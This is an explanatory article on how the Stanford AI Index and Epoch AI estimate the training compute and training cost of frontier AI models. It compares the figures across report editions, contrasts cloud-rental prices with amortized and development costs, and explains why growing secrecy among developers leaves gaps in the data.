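# Stanford AI Index estimates of frontier training compute and cost

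## What the AI Index publishes and how training compute is estimated

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, an annual report on the state of artificial intelligence. It covers topics including publications, patents, hardware and open-source software, and its research and development chapter gives the amount of computing used to train leading AI models. The 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions also estimate the cost of that computing. The best-known estimates, $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, appeared in 2024.

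Stanford's AI Index gets its compute figures from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that started in 2021 and keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centers. Epoch and Stanford staff also wrote a paper together on training costs, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), with support from an AI Index grant. An AI Index figure that matches an Epoch figure does not independently confirm it, because the two are usually the same figure.

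### How a model gets into the data

The AI Index tracks what Epoch AI calls notable models, which Epoch's staff select by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art on a recognized benchmark (a standard test), having more than 1,000 citations, having more than a million monthly users, being historically important, or costing more than one million dollars to develop. An automated search looks for new releases every week, and staff add others that they come across. The full database holds more than 3,500 models going back to 1950. About 900 of them counted as notable at the time of the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

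This curated list is not exhaustive, and Epoch keeps adding older models after the snapshot used for each edition (17 March 2025 for the 2025 edition, 12 February 2026 for the next one). The 2025 edition counted 61 notable models from 2024, down from 105 for 2023. The Stanford AI Index's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows 98 for 2024 and 119 for 2023, so much of the apparent drop came from counting too early.

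Other gaps come from secrecy. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) confirmed 81 very large models and listed another 86 that might be as large but had no confirmed training details. They searched benchmark leaderboards, model repositories and news in 15 languages besides English, but could not say how many models laboratories had trained without announcing them.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

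Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of these operations a chip performs each second.

Two footnotes in Stanford's AI Index reports confuse total operations with operations per second. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) defines FLOP correctly in a footnote but ends the note by giving AI models a "FLOP rate", which only a machine can have. The 2025 edition corrects that sentence, but another of its footnotes defines a petaFLOP as 10^15 operations "per second". The charts show totals, so "per second" does not apply to them. If Gemini Ultra's 50 billion petaFLOP were a speed, reaching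 it would take about 180 billion of Google's TPU v4 chips running at full speed simultaneously.

Two conventions affect comparisons between sources. Epoch AI's methods page, *Estimation*, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, while some papers count it as one, which halves the total. The AI Index's figures cover only the final training run, which produces the released model, and exclude earlier experiments and failed attempts.

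### Three ways to estimate training compute

When a developer reports its training compute, Epoch records that figure. Otherwise, it has three methods for estimating compute, which the 2025 and 2026 editions both summarize in a footnote.

Epoch prefers to count operations whenever it has enough information. A parameter is a number that the model learns in training, and a token is a word or piece of a word. To pass one token through the model, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, so the forward pass costs about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. Two plus four makes six:

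training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule holds for dense language models, which use every parameter on every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count. If the developer trains on the same text several times, each pass adds to the token total.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is an easy case. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

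6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The entry in *Compute-intensive models*, a public table drawn from Epoch's database, is based on the more exact count of 15.6 trillion tokens and lists 3.8 × 10^25, the same figure as in Meta's paper.

The shortcut of multiplying parameters by tokens by six is less accurate for small models. Epoch also counts operations layer by layer for the original 2017 Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 7,000 petaFLOP. The AI Index lists 7,400 petaFLOP. The shortcut would give about 9,600 petaFLOP, which is too high because 62 million of the model's 213 million parameters are in lookup tables that need almost no arithmetic. Such tables hold a tiny share of the parameters in a model the size of Llama 3.1.

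If the parameters or the training data are unknown, Epoch turns to the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization rate

The utilization rate is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so large runs typically reach 30–50%. Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI reported that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip, though the work was spread over many chips. A V100 peaks at 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s in the number format that Epoch assumes. Multiplying that speed by the training time and a 30% utilization rate gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

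Llama 3.1-405B can also be used to test this method. Meta trained it on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, and the 2025 edition gives a training time of about 90 days. At the H100's peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, the usual range of utilization gives 3.8 to 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The bottom of that range matches the estimate from parameters and tokens. With only the hardware details, assuming 40% utilization would have produced an estimate a third too high. That error is tolerable, but it shows why Epoch prefers to count from parameters and tokens.

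As a last resort, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a model with a given score would have needed. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the procedure by hiding the compute of known models one at a time and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true value.

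That test probably makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is. The hidden models came largely from open developers such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but the method is mainly used on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If a closed laboratory has better training recipes, its models score higher for the same compute, and the curve overestimates their training compute. Epoch limits this problem by fitting the curve only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also does not apply the method to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, because they do extra computing while they answer and their scores therefore don't track training compute in the same way.

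Every entry in the database has a confidence label that represents a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. An entry is still Confident if only the utilization rate is unknown. An unknown number format can change a hardware estimate fourfold and lower the label to Likely. An estimate that depends on guesses about both the hardware and the training time is usually Speculative, and Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example.

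### A hard case: Gemini Ultra

Google did not disclose how many chips trained Gemini Ultra or how long the run took. The 2024 edition nevertheless states without qualification that the model "required 50 billion petaFLOPs", or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's database, however, describes the number as "an estimate based on limited evidence" that combines benchmark scores with "guesstimates" about the hardware, and it rates the entry Speculative. Taken literally, that label means a range of about 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

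That range is too wide to be very useful, but plausible inputs can narrow it. Epoch's entry lists 57,000 TPU v4 chips, each with a peak of 275 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and the 2025 edition gives a training time of around 100 days. At 40% utilization, these inputs give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, very close to the published figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the training time, like the other inputs, was not disclosed.

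Press reporting put the stock of TPU v4 chips for the Gemini effort at 77,000, and a four-month run is about as easy to defend as a 100-day one. With those inputs and the same utilization, the total is 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP, three quarters more than the AI Index's figure. Using low values for all three inputs (57,000 chips, 100 days, 30% utilization) gives 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and using high values (77,000 chips, four months, 50% utilization) gives 1.1 × 10^26. The total is therefore probably between 4 and 11 × 10^25 FLOP, with the AI Index's figure toward the bottom of that range.

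The evidence for GPT-4 is also secondhand, but Epoch did calculate an interval for it. Epoch estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% probability that the true value is between 8.2 × 10^24 and 4.4 × 10^25. This interval is much narrower than the range implied by the Speculative label on the same entry, and it makes it likely, though not certain, that Gemini Ultra used more compute than GPT-4.

### The figures by edition

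The 2024 and 2025 editions illustrate the growth in training compute with a few examples. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped make GPUs (graphics chips) the standard hardware for AI, took an estimated 470 petaFLOP to train, and the Transformer took 7,400. For a current model, the 2024 edition uses Gemini Ultra at 50 billion petaFLOP, and the 2025 edition uses OpenAI's GPT-4o at 38 billion. The 2025 figure is lower because the example changed, not because compute fell. The 2025 edition adds Epoch's estimate that the training compute of notable models doubles roughly every five months. The examples roughly fit that pace, since compute grew by a factor of about 80 million from AlexNet to GPT-4o, or 26 doublings in a little under twelve years.

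The AI Index's training compute figures are estimated in different ways, which the printed numbers don't show. Epoch's data lists both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B at 38 billion petaFLOP. Anyone can check the Llama figure with simple arithmetic, but the GPT-4o figure is inferred from benchmark scores. The 2025 edition doesn't mention this when it reports the GPT-4o figure, and has only a general footnote on methods near the previous chart.

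By the 2026 edition, missing data has become a problem for the whole series. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models, so the inputs to the two better methods are missing for those models. Stanford still reports that US models use more compute than Chinese ones, but says it cannot fully substantiate the comparison for recent years because the US developers have not directly reported their training compute. Chinese developers do not always give firm inputs either. For ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Epoch applies the factor-of-six rule to a parameter count and a token count that it describes as speculative in its notes. The gap between the countries may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

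The 2026 edition also reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 per year since 2022. This figure does not directly measure the compute of any single model.

### The largest models of 2025 and 2026

Epoch keeps a separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which had 33 entries in mid-2025. The evidence for these entries is mixed. The list uses coarser labels than Epoch's main database, which classes GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini Ultra as Speculative.

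| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, training time, company statements | High-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with related models | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5.0 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores and hardware guesses | Low-precision |
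| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | High-precision |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Secondhand reports on hardware and duration | Low-precision |

Epoch labels its estimates for Grok-2 and Grok-3 "high-precision", but they are not independent of each other. The notes for Grok-3 cite xAI's statement that it took around 15 times the compute of Grok-2, and the notes for Grok-2 cite its ratio to Grok-3. Both estimates also rely on the size of xAI's cluster, 100,000 H100 chips. For several other models on the list, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch gives no number and says only that they probably passed 10^25.

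As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was that of xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, shows the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace a new record should arrive within months. One possible explanation for the lack of a new record since 2025 is that larger runs have taken place but their details aren't public. Another is that companies have been using a great deal of compute on experiments to find better training recipes, as *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news outlet Transformer, reports. It also reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. If that is right, benchmark scores have become a poor guide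 to the training compute of the largest models, for which Epoch has little other evidence.

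## How the dollar estimates are made and what each edition reported

The AI Index estimates a training cost by multiplying chip-hours by a cloud provider's rental price. One chip-hour is one accelerator chip (a GPU or one of Google's TPUs) in use for one hour. The 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions all use this method, but the rules for choosing models and prices changed between editions. The figure for GPT-3 more than doubled from the 2023 edition to the 2024 edition.

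### The 2023 procedure

The Index's own research team made the first estimates, for Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*. Members of the steering committee picked 35 large language and multimodal models (the latter handle images or other media as well as text). The team found enough data to estimate training costs for 23 of them.

When a developer had disclosed its hardware and training time, the team used those figures. When the training time was missing, the team calculated it from the training compute, the chips' speed and the utilization rate. Every paper that reported a utilization rate gave a value between 30% and 50%, so the team assumed 40% for the others. This assumption makes the cost estimate 25% too high if a run achieved 50%, and 25% too low if it achieved 30%.

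The team then looked for the rental price that best matched the hardware and the organization that trained the model. If it had one quote from before the run and another from after, it assumed the price fell by a constant percentage each month between the two dates. With quotes of $4 and $1 an hour, for example, this rule gives $2 for a run halfway between them, while a straight line would give $2.50.

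Each estimate carried a tag of high, mid or low, which showed the likely direction of an error but not its size. The estimate for Google's PaLM was tagged high because the team used the price Google charges outside customers for TPU v4 chips, and Google's internal cost is probably lower. The estimate for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 was tagged low because the team used a price from January 2023, $0.55 an hour for an Nvidia V100. Baidu released the model in July 2021, when the chip probably cost more to rent.

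The 2023 cost figure for Minerva is easy to misread. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific and mathematical text. Stanford HAI puts Minerva's training compute at roughly nine times that of GPT-3 but its cost at only $1.03 million, compared with $1.80 million for GPT-3 and $8.01 million for PaLM. Apparently, the compute figure includes PaLM's original training, while the cost figure covers only the extra training.

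### The procedure since 2024

For the 2024 edition, the Stanford AI Index brought in Epoch AI, where Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman led the work. They replaced the hand-picked list with a filter on Epoch's database. A model qualified if its developer released it after 1 September 2015 and its training compute was above the median for a two-year window centered on its release date. This left 138 models, and 48 of them had enough information for a cost estimate.

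For those 48, Epoch took the training time and the type, number and utilization rate of the chips from papers, press releases and technical reports. It took prices from old Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud price lists saved in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.

The rule for choosing among those prices is quite specific. Epoch starts from the model's publication date and subtracts the length of the training run and a further two months. That gives roughly the start of training, if the developer published two months after the run ended. Epoch then takes the most recent price at that date from the cloud provider that the developer used, at the rate for customers who commit to renting for three years. Often there is no such price, and the appendix sets out what Epoch does instead:

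- If the provider has no price for the hardware at that date, Epoch uses its price from a different date or, failing that, another provider's price for the same hardware.
- If there is no three-year rate, Epoch estimates one from the provider's other rates, using the average discount that the provider gives for a three-year commitment.
- If the price lists don't have the exact version of a chip, Epoch uses the general type, such as "Nvidia A100" for one particular A100 model.

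A three-year commitment is far longer than any of these training runs. Those whose duration the Index discusses lasted about 100 days at most. The rate therefore suits a customer with plenty of other work for the chips. A company that rented the same chips for only three months would normally pay more per hour.

Epoch also adjusted the results for inflation, though the footnote about this doesn't give the base year. The 2023 edition mentions no such adjustment.

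The new procedure is more systematic, but the published results include less information about uncertainty. The AI Index dropped the high, mid and low tags and did not add error ranges. The 2024 bar chart gives GPT-4's cost to the dollar, as $78,352,034, although the hardware and training time used to calculate it come from secondhand reports.

The $191 million estimate for Gemini Ultra has the same weakness. Running 57,000 chips for 100 days uses about 137 million chip-hours, so the published cost implies a price of about $1.40 per chip-hour. If the run used 77,000 chips for four months, which is also plausible, it would cost about $310 million at the same price.

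For the 2025 edition, the Stanford AI Index and Epoch kept the pricing rule but narrowed the filter to models that were among the top 10 by training compute when released. They also added the original Transformer for context. The narrower filter probably explains why BERT-Large, a small Google language model from 2018, has a cost estimate in the 2024 edition but not in the 2025 edition.

All three editions also plot cost against training compute and report a close relationship. This relationship is partly built into the method, because chip-hours determine the cost and are also one of the main ways to estimate compute. In 2023 the team sometimes derived the chip-hours from the compute instead. The charts fairly describe the estimates, but they aren't independent evidence that compute drives what companies spend.

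### Repricing Llama 3.1-405B

Llama 3.1-405B is a good test of how much the hourly price matters, because its developer published the chip-hours. The model card from Meta lists 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. In its 2025 edition, the Stanford AI Index puts the cost at $170 million, which implies:

$170 million ÷ 30.84 million chip-hours ≈ $5.51 per chip-hour

The edition doesn't print the price that Epoch used, so $5.51 is an inference, and it depends on Epoch having used the model card's total. The edition's own training time of about 90 days would make 35.4 million chip-hours on Meta's 16,384 chips. In that case the implied price is $4.80. (The model card's total corresponds to 78 days on the same number of chips.)

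When Epoch AI later estimated the cost of xAI's Grok 4, it used a much lower rental price for the same type of chip, with a 90% interval of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour. Applying that price to Llama 3.1-405B gives:

30.84 million × $1.90 ≈ $59 million

30.84 million × $2.20 ≈ $68 million

The same training run on the same chips therefore costs either $170 million or a little over a third of that, depending only on the hourly price.

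This doesn't show that the AI Index made a mistake, because the dates and contracts differ. Meta released the model in July 2024, so the Index's rule would use a price from about February of that year, while Grok 4 is a 2025 model. The rule also requires a large cloud provider's published three-year rate, whereas Epoch's later range is for H100 rental in general and has no stated contract length. Meta trained Llama on its own cluster, not a cloud provider's, so the price presumably came from another company's list.

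Comparing the two published costs is misleading because the estimates use such different prices. Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million is 2.9 times Llama's $170 million, but Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used 246 million chip-hours, eight times as many as Llama. The costs therefore leave out most of the growth in the resources used.

### The figures by edition

The table gives the costs from the bar charts in the 2024 and 2025 editions, along with the 2023 figures for the same models. A dash means the edition's bar chart has no figure for that model. The 2025 edition rounds nearly all its figures to roughly the nearest million.

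| Model | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Google, 2017) | – | $930 | $670 |
| BERT-Large (Google, 2018) | – | $3,288 | – |
| RoBERTa Large (Meta, 2019) | – | $160,018 | $160,000 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | $1.80 million | $4.32 million | $4 million |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia, 2021) | $11.35 million | $6.41 million | $6 million |
| LaMDA (Google, 2022) | – | $1.32 million | $1 million |
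| PaLM (Google, 2022) | $8.01 million | $12.39 million | $12 million |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | – | $78.35 million | $79 million |
| PaLM 2 (Google, 2023) | – | – | $29 million |
| Llama 2-70B (Meta, 2023) | – | $3.93 million | $3 million |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute, 2023) | – | – | $26 million |
| Gemini Ultra (Google, 2023) | – | $191.4 million | $192 million |
| Mistral Large (Mistral AI, 2024) | – | – | $41 million |
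| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta, 2024) | – | – | $170 million |
| Grok-2 (xAI, 2024) | – | – | $107 million |

The 2023 chart covers 20 other models, with estimates ranging from about $10,000 for ERNIE 3.0 to $8.55 million for DeepMind's Gopher. Stanford HAI highlighted the contrast between OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost an estimated $50,000 to train in 2019, and PaLM, which cost an estimated 160 times as much three years later.

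The largest revisions came in the 2024 edition. The estimate for GPT-3 rose by 140% and the one for PaLM by 55%, while the one for Megatron-Turing NLG fell by 44%. As a result, Megatron-Turing NLG went from costing about 40% more than PaLM in the 2023 edition to about half as much in the 2024 edition. The Stanford AI Index describes the 2024 estimates as more robust because of the work with Epoch, but it doesn't explain the change for any individual model. Inflation can't be the main reason, because US consumer prices rose by less than a fifth between 2020 and 2023, and adjusting for inflation would have raised the Megatron-Turing NLG estimate.

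The 2023 team tagged its estimate for PaLM as high because Google's internal cost was probably below the public cloud price. The 2024 estimate is even higher, but it also uses cloud prices, so both figures could be above what Google spent.

Because of these revisions, a cost trend should be based on figures from a single edition. The estimated cost grows 18-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 within the 2024 edition, but it appears to grow 44-fold if the GPT-3 figure comes from the 2023 edition.

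The changes between 2024 and 2025 are much smaller, and rounding accounts for most of them. The Transformer's cost fell by 28%, which matters little for a model that cost less than $1,000. Llama 2-70B went from $3.93 million to $3 million, where ordinary rounding would give $4 million, so either Epoch lowered the estimate or someone cut off the decimals. GPT-4 (from about $78 million to $79 million) and Gemini Ultra (from about $191 million to $192 million) each rose by less than 1%, so their estimates are effectively unchanged. The Stanford AI Index says it worked with Epoch to update and refine the numbers, but it doesn't discuss particular models.

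The 2025 edition also quotes three dollar figures that, unlike those in the table, are not AI Index estimates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indicated that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2024 that training runs costing around $1 billion were already underway. The third figure is the reported cost of about $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. According to a footnote, some reports dispute that number because the full development cost would include salaries, research and capital spending.

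### Few prices for 2024 models

By 2025, a shortage of public information was seriously limiting the cost series. The 2025 Stanford AI Index calls Llama 3.1-405B "one of the few 2024 models" for which Epoch could estimate a training cost, and it attributes the lack of estimates to companies disclosing less as competition grows. Its cost charts name only four models from 2024: Llama 3.1-405B, Grok-2, Mistral Large and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B.

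Some of that year's most important models, such as GPT-4o, have compute figures in the edition but no cost estimates. GPT-4o's compute figure is based on benchmark scores, which don't show which chips trained it or for how long. Without the type of chip, there is no rental price to look up.

This leaves a biased sample. Llama 3.1-405B has a cost estimate because Meta published its chip-hours, and a more expensive run by a more secretive company would not appear in the chart. The highest cost in the 2025 edition is still that of Gemini Ultra, released in 2023, and all three 2024 models in the table cost less. That doesn't mean frontier training costs had stopped rising. Amodei's remark about billion-dollar runs suggests that such runs were already taking place, although he didn't name a model.

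The cost data may also be older than the rest of the chapter. The 2025 edition credits its cost charts to Epoch data from 2024 and its compute charts to Epoch data from 2025.

### Cost reporting in the 2026 edition

The Stanford AI Index published its cost estimates in the research and development chapter for three years. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), that chapter still covers parameters, training compute, hardware and energy, but its table of contents has no section on training cost. The report's 15 main findings don't include a training cost either. A dollar figure could still appear elsewhere in the report, which has nine chapters, including one on the economy.

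Neither the chapter's overview nor its list of highlights gives a reason for the change. Secrecy about training runs may be part of the explanation, but it is probably not all of it. The 2026 chapter estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of CO₂ equivalent. In 2025 the Stanford AI Index estimated emissions with a calculator that takes the hardware type and number of chip-hours as inputs. If the team used the same calculator again, it already had the main inputs for estimating Grok 4's training cost.

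Epoch has continued to publish cost estimates. In *The price of the frontier*, the writer Dror Poleg uses Epoch's database to chart the most expensive training run to date, in 2023 dollars, with data up to July 2026. These are amortized costs, which count the hardware's depreciation during the run and the energy it uses, so they can't simply be appended to the AI Index's cloud-price series.

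## What the dollar figures include and leave out

Training GPT-4 cost $40 million, $78 million or $800 million, depending on what the figure includes. The $78 million is the AI Index's estimate based on cloud prices. The other two come from Cottier and colleagues, a team from Epoch and Stanford that estimated the costs of the same models in several ways.

| Cost | What it counts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
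| Cloud-price estimate | Renting the chips for the final training run | $78 million |
| Amortized cost | The value that owned hardware loses during the final run, plus energy | $40 million |
| Acquisition cost | Buying all the hardware used for the run | $800 million |
| Development cost | Hardware and energy for the final run and experiments, plus research staff | About $140–190 million |

The development cost is an inference from the team's results, explained below.

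Quoted figures differ in whether they assume rented or owned hardware, whether they count only the final training run, and whether they cover one model or a whole company's spending.

None of these costs is complete. Cloud rent includes energy and networking, as Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) explain in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a web summary of their paper. The rent presumably also covers the provider's buildings, staff and profit. The other three costs leave out the data center building, the people who run it and the purchase of training data.

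### Amortized and acquisition cost

To estimate what a cluster cost to buy, Cottier and colleagues start with the price of a single chip. They multiply it by about 1.64 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network between servers. For Nvidia's A100, which sold for $15,000 in 2020, the server factor is 1.66:

$15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $30,600 per chip

Multiplying the cost per chip by the number of chips gives the acquisition cost. A company that buys its own cluster pays this up front, but the chips can do other work before and after the run. The amortized cost therefore counts only the value the hardware loses during the run.

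The team assumes that hardware loses value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which newer GPUs improve in performance per dollar. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so after one year the hardware keeps 10^−0.14, or about 72%, of its value. The calculation has two steps:

value at start of run = acquisition cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the hardware became available)

amortized cost ≈ value at start of run × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

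A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32. The second step treats the loss of value as linear, which would give 32% for a full year instead of 28%, but the difference is negligible for a run of a few months. The team accepts this approximation because it needs only chip-hours, which are easier to estimate than the number of chips and the length of the run separately.

Suppose that new hardware costs $30,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the servers and network:

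$30,000 × 0.32 ÷ 8,760 ≈ $1.10 per chip-hour

If the hardware is a year old when the run starts, the result is about $0.80. Energy is added to that figure, but it averages only 9% of the amortized cost across the models in the study.

The same steps explain the gap between the $800 million and $40 million figures for GPT-4. GPT-4 reportedly trained on A100s, which the team assumes buyers could get from about August 2020. OpenAI finished the run in August 2022. If it took three months, the hardware was about 1.75 years old at the start and worth about $455 million. Three months of use then cost about $37 million, and energy accounts for most of the rest of the $40 million. The $40 million excludes the $345 million in value that the hardware had lost before training began.

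### Why GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra change places

Gemini Ultra cost $191 million to train at cloud prices, about two and a half times as much as GPT-4. Its amortized cost was lower than GPT-4's, at $30 million compared with $40 million. GPT-4's cost at cloud prices was about twice its amortized cost, which is typical of the models in the study, but Gemini Ultra's was more than six times its amortized cost.

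The difference comes from Google's TPUs. Google rents these chips out but has never sold them, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues made two estimates of what a TPU v4 costs Google:

- Scaling down from the estimated manufacturing cost of Nvidia's H100 gives $2,203. This is probably too low, because it leaves out research and development and the higher cost of making chips in smaller numbers.
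- The price of a GPU with equivalent performance would be $12,119. This is probably too high, because it includes the seller's markup.

The team used the geometric mean, $5,176. The server and network factors raise this to about $10,400 per chip, a third of the figure for an A100.

Rental prices for the two chips differ much less. The AI Index's figure for Gemini Ultra implies about $1.40 per chip-hour. Its figure for GPT-4 implies nearly the same price, if the leaked accounts of roughly 25,000 A100s running for three months are right. Similar prices make sense because the chips have similar peak speeds. A cloud customer would therefore pay about the same for either, while Google gets its own chips at closer to cost.

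The new ranking depends heavily on the $5,176 TPU price. At the higher price, Gemini Ultra's amortized cost would be around $65 million, well above GPT-4's. The team's error range for models trained on GPUs is 0.3 to 4 times the estimated amortized cost, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. For TPUs the range is 0.2 to 5 times, or $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra. Google probably trained more cheaply than the cloud price suggests, but these estimates are too uncertain to show which model cost more.

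### Development cost and Altman's "more than" $100 million

Critics often say the AI Index's figures understate what a model costs to develop because they cover only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated the development costs of GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3).

They first had to estimate how much compute went into experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. The evidence was thin:

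- The smaller versions of GPT-3 add at least 14% to the compute of the main run.
- The developers of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 63% of their compute on smaller models.
- OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- Across Meta's AI infrastructure, one published estimate has one unit of experimentation for every two of training.

From this the team concluded that total compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2.

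The team estimated staff cost by multiplying the number of contributors by their pay and by the share of their time spent on the model. The time share is largely guesswork, with a range of 5% to 80% per person for three of the four models. On these assumptions, staff make up 29–49% of development cost, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. Leaving out equity, which is hard to value at a young company, lowers the staff share to 19–33%. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, partly because its hardware was cheap and partly because Google listed 941 contributors, compared with OpenAI's 284 for GPT-4.

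The team estimates that hardware for all of GPT-4's development cost $90 million. If that was 47–64% of the total, GPT-4 cost about $140–190 million to develop.

This range helps interpret the statement that critics most often cite against the AI Index's $78 million estimate. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Sam Altman "vaguely pegged" GPT-4's training cost at "more than" $100 million. If Altman meant the whole development effort, his figure doesn't conflict with the AI Index's. If he meant only the final run, the AI Index's figure is at least a fifth too low, which would be a small error for this method.

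An online forum report puts the cost of GPT-4 much higher, at half a billion dollars. This includes the purchase of all the hardware, plus salaries, energy and other running costs while OpenAI was creating the model. The report's author argues that long rental contracts resemble a purchase because they cover most of a chip's useful life. A commenter replied that this charges GPT-4 for chips that go on to do other work. If a company buys $375 million of chips and uses them for 18 months, including nine months of testing and training, the commenter would assign half the cost, or $188 million, to the model. The objection is right as far as the cost of GPT-4 itself is concerned, but the half-billion figure is more useful for estimating how much capital a new competitor would need.

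Newer evidence suggests that experiments take a larger share than the 2024 study assumed. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used stock-market filings from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and earlier estimates for OpenAI. Final runs made up 9.6% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Total R&D compute spending was therefore about four to ten times the cost of the final runs.

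These percentages don't justify multiplying GPT-4's $78 million by ten, because they cover whole companies, including basic research and models they never released, and date from 2024 and 2025. They also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. OpenAI's total of $5 billion is uncertain too. Epoch AI took it from press reports on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and had to guess how many years OpenAI spread its research costs over. Still, the gap between final runs and total spending is so large at all three companies that these problems are unlikely to account for all of it.

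### Are cloud prices too high?

Another criticism is that cloud list prices overstate what large developers pay. Cottier and colleagues agree, because these developers usually own their hardware or rent it through private deals. Cottier and colleagues recommend using amortized cost for frontier models wherever the data allow it.

The estimates use the discounted three-year rate even for short runs. When the researchers asked cloud providers for custom quotes, the offers were sometimes well below list prices. They concluded that the three-year rate was the closest, on average, to what a developer would be offered for a shorter commitment.

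The team could check its methods against reported costs for only two models. For BLOOM, the project's grant and energy records suggest the final run cost about $1.2 million. The cloud method gives $2 million and the amortized method $0.8 million. For OPT-175B, Meta's training logbook gives 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud method gives $1.5 million and the amortized method $0.7 million.

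Cloud prices were too high in one case and too low in the other, while amortized cost was too low in both. Two runs of about $1–2 million are weak evidence about runs a hundred times larger, but they are a reason not to treat amortized cost as the true cost and the cloud price as an inflated version of it. Amortized cost may have been too low partly because the formula counts only the hours when chips are training the model, although an owner's chips also lose value while idle between jobs.

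### Missing models, false precision and a circular chart

Secrecy keeps many recent models out of the AI Index's cost charts, but outsiders can sometimes still estimate a model's cost, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Using satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona and a third-party estimate, Epoch assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

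Multiplying the low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the high values gives $1.2 billion. The geometric mean is about $390 million, twice the highest cost in the 2025 edition. An estimate this rough may not suit a bar chart without error bars, but leaving out GPT-4.5 makes frontier training look cheaper than it probably was.

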